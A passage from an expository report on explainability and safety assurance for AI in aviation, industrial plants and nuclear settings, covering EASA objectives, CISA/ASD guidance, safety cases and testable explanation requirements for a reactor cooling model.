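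One of EASA's objectives for operation, EXP-12, is that people can use an explanation "to assess the appropriateness of the decision". EASA suggests that the explanation might include the system's goal, the factors it weighed, any trade-offs it made and the sources of its data. For a system that suggests diversion airports, an applicant could document that each suggestion shows the expected landing time, the fuel left and the source of the weather report. That would show that the explanation has the right content, but to show that crews can use it to judge a suggestion, the applicant would also have to put them in a simulator, make some suggestions wrong and count how many of those they reject.

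Another objective, EXP-05, requires a system to monitor its inputs against its operating domain, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". If the reactor were an aircraft system, it would therefore have to raise an alert both at a flow of 10 and at the unusual combination of a flow of 44 and a temperature of 156 °C, so a range check alone would not be enough. Two further objectives would give operators the warning that the cooling model lacked, by requiring timely information about unsafe conditions and training in how to respond to such alerts.

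EASA also wants the crew to be told before the AI does something that affects the flight, such as lowering the landing gear. It accepts that the explanation can come afterwards in an emergency that leaves no time to read it.

EASA wants recordings that let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and find where communication between the crew and the AI failed. On an aircraft, the memory that stores these recordings has to survive a crash. EASA's expectations are far more specific than the AI Act's rule on records.

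The weakest objective is EXP-17, under which applicants should ensure that each explanation is valid. EASA suggests means of compliance for most of the neighbouring objectives but none for this one. An applicant could submit SHAP values without testing whether they predict the model's behaviour, and an assessor would have no agreed threshold for rejecting them. Werner (2026) argues more broadly in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA doesn't specify the tools or processes for meeting its objectives.

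EASA compensates by limiting what AI may do, even when a model's decisions can be explained well. Aviation grades software by the harm its failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) downwards. EASA will at first accept no models trained on labelled examples at levels A and B, because it does not yet have means of compliance for some of the hardest objectives. It will accept models that learn without labels only at level D, where a failure would have minor effects.

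These objectives are not yet law. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications, NPA 2025-07, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the proposal keeps the limits on criticality and prevents safety-related systems from learning while in service. Developers would retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change. Engineers could then examine each version before anyone relied on it, which would deal with the problem of the pump alarm whose tree changes every night.

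The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It told Halldale that systems whose decision-making nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical uses, and that people must remain the only decision-makers. EASA's levels 2 and 3 allow more than that. The pilots take a position close to Rudin's, but would apply it even where an opaque model performs better.

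The comment period for the proposal closed in March 2026. EASA planned a second proposal that year to apply the general framework to particular fields such as flight operations. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had yet to publish the second proposal or its responses to the comments on the first.

In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next guidance, which adds level 3 and reinforcement learning, the method used at Yokkaichi. In a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operation. Bainbridge raised much the same question about plant operators in 1983.

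### Plants and infrastructure

Industrial plants have no equivalent of EASA's objectives. The closest is voluntary guidance published in December 2025 by CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, with partners in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies list lack of explainability as a risk because it makes errors harder to diagnose and systems harder to audit. The effects they expect include longer recovery times and hazards to functional safety.

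To reduce this risk, the agencies advise plants to explore readable models and explanation tools where possible, and operators to ask for clear documentation of how an AI system reaches its outputs. But they call it "an open question" whether such tools are adequate for operational technology. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, partly because the models can invent plausible but false information.

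Most of the practical measures work without an explanation. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that plants:

- train staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a second sensor or what they can see and hear
- log the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity of its own, so that investigators can separate its actions from a person's
- set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to the operator
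- require suppliers to disclose signs that the AI can give improper advice

The agencies would also limit direct control by AI without a person in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

They also want plants to know how a system's false alarms compare with the number of real faults, which can matter more to an operator than the reason for any one alarm. Suppose a fault detector checks 10,000 pump-days, ten of which contain a real fault. If it catches 90% of the faults and raises a false alarm on 2% of healthy days, it produces nine correct alarms and about 200 false ones, so only about 4% of its alarms are real. If every alarm came with a persuasive explanation, technicians would be sent to many healthy pumps.

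Nuclear regulators also start from the consequences of failure. In 2024, the regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. Under these principles, the scrutiny a system needs depends on how serious its failure would be and how much it does without people. The regulators expect the usual principles of nuclear safety engineering to still apply. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 strategic plan uses a scale similar to EASA's, from AI that gives people insights to machines that decide without human intervention, and the commission expects more autonomous systems to need closer scrutiny. Under this approach, a program that helps engineers search old maintenance reports could be opaque, while one that moved control rods would face far greater demands even if it explained every movement.

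### What explanations add to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Operators of British offshore platforms have had to prepare one since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha explosion, which killed 167 people in 1988. The argument divides a main claim, such as "the reactor is safe with the cooling model in use", into smaller claims, each narrow enough for evidence to support directly. An assessor can then challenge any claim separately.

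Yan Jia, John McDermid, Tom Lawton and Ibrahim Habli used the ventilator model described earlier to study where explanations fit into such an argument. They concluded that explanation methods can provide valuable evidence but can't by themselves establish that a system is safe. For instance, an attribution can support the claim that the model relies on factors a clinician would consider, but it can't show how often the model is wrong or what happens to the patient when it is.

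A safety case for the reactor would have the same division.

| Claim | Main evidence | What an explanation could add |
|---|---|---|
| The model responds sensibly to its inputs | Engineers' review | Attributions across the operating domain |
| It performs well at flows of 40 to 80 | Test results | Reasons for the failed tests |
| Operators catch its mistakes | Simulator trials | The display that the trials evaluate |
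| The reactor stays below 180 °C even if the model is wrong | Calculations and tests for the monitor and fallback | Nothing |
| Engineers have considered every way of running the plant | Hazard study | Occasional clues, such as a valve that closes at low flow |

Explanations help most with the first claim, but they could also make it look stronger than it is. Attributions from steady production would show the model following the rule that less flow means less cooling, which is chemically sensible at those flows. An assessor might accept this as evidence that the model "understands" the reactor, even though the same rule fails during a start-up.

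An explanation also needs its own support before it can count as evidence. If the safety case relies on SHAP values, it needs another claim, backed by tests, that these values are faithful to this model over this range of inputs. Otherwise the case uses one unchecked piece of software as evidence for another.

Safety cases, like explanations, can persuade without being sound. After a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people aboard died, an official review found that its safety case had missed serious design hazards. The people preparing it had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe. People preparing a safety case for a learned controller could make the same mistake by collecting only explanations that make the model look reasonable.

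### Building explanations with operators

The European research project EXPLAIN, in which ABB took part, aimed to involve plant experts and operators throughout the development of machine learning for the process industries, instead of adding an explanation once the model was finished. One of its prototypes was for flotation, which separates valuable minerals from crushed ore. Air bubbles carry the mineral particles to the surface of a tank, where they form a froth that the plant skims off. Operators adjust the air, the froth depth and the chemicals.

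Flotation is a good process for testing explanations of a model's predictions, because operators may know things the model doesn't. They can see the colour and texture of the froth, while a laboratory may need hours to confirm its metal content. If a model predicts a drop in quality and the explanation is the air flow, an operator can look at the froth to judge whether that makes sense. The factory workers at Siemens made a similar check when they compared a marked spot with a faultless board. But flotation usually gives operators time to think, so success there would be little evidence that explanations help when a reactor is overheating.

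### From a vague requirement to a testable one

"Operators shall understand the output" is a typical requirement, but no test can show that a system fails it. Even careful documents often have this problem. In a fictional example of buying an AI system for generator maintenance, CISA and ASD's ACSC set targets of 30 days' warning, a 25% cut in downtime and a 15% cut in maintenance costs, but they say only that false alarms should be "rare and provide context".

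For the cooling model, engineers could replace the vague sentence with five requirements, each with a test.

| | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| **Content** | When the valve moves by more than 5 points in ten minutes, the display shows the old and new openings, the input that contributed most, its old and new values, and the instrument to check | Compare the messages with the plant's records |
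| **Recipient** | An operator on shift with no training in data science can tell whether to intervene | At least 18 of 20 operators respond correctly on a simulator |
| **Deadline** | The message appears within 10 seconds of the movement | Measure the delay during a flood of other alarms |
| **Accuracy** | The explanation predicts the valve opening to within 3 points if flow, temperature or both return to their old values | No failures in 299 randomly chosen cases |
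| **Outside the operating domain** | Within 2 seconds of the flow leaving the range 40 to 80, a warning to take manual control replaces the explanation. If nobody does so within 60 seconds, the fallback starts | Simulate start-ups and other readings outside the range |

A message that met the first requirement might read: "Cooling valve closed from 50% to 40%. Main cause: feed flow fell from 60 to 45. Check the flow meter."

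As in the trial proposed earlier, the model's action in the simulator test should be right for only half the operators, so a group of 20 that always overrode it would score only 10. The pass mark is 18, which makes passing by luck unlikely. If only 70% of operators could respond correctly, a group would pass less than 4% of the time.

The deadline has to be based on the time the process allows. In the start-up example, the operator had 240 seconds between the reactor reaching 165 °C and the fallback taking over. Suppose trials show that operators need 30 seconds to notice and read a message, 90 to check the instruments and 60 to set the cooling by hand. That leaves 60 seconds for the software, so a 10-second limit would keep 50 in reserve. The attributions for the ventilator model took one to two minutes, so they would miss this limit. The cooling model has only two inputs, so its Shapley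 values need four runs of the model and should easily meet it.

The accuracy test is easy to run because engineers can use a copy of the controller. If one explanation in 100 were wrong, the chance of 299 successes in a row would be about 5%. A run of 299 successes therefore supports an accuracy of at least 99% in the conditions the engineers sampled. They should sample only from the operating domain because the display gives no explanation outside it.

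None of these requirements would reveal a new catalyst. The engineers could add a sixth, that the display warns the operator when the reactor's temperature departs from the forecast. In the earlier example, 95% of forecasts were within 1.5 °C. With one forecast a minute, warning after every error above 1.5 °C would produce about 26,000 false warnings a year. Waiting for three such errors in a row would reduce this to about 66 if the errors were independent. In a real reactor they usually aren't, because whatever disturbs one forecast tends to disturb the next, so the engineers would have to set the rule from the plant's records. The operator would then learn that the reactor was running hotter than forecast, even though nobody had listed a new catalyst as a hazard.
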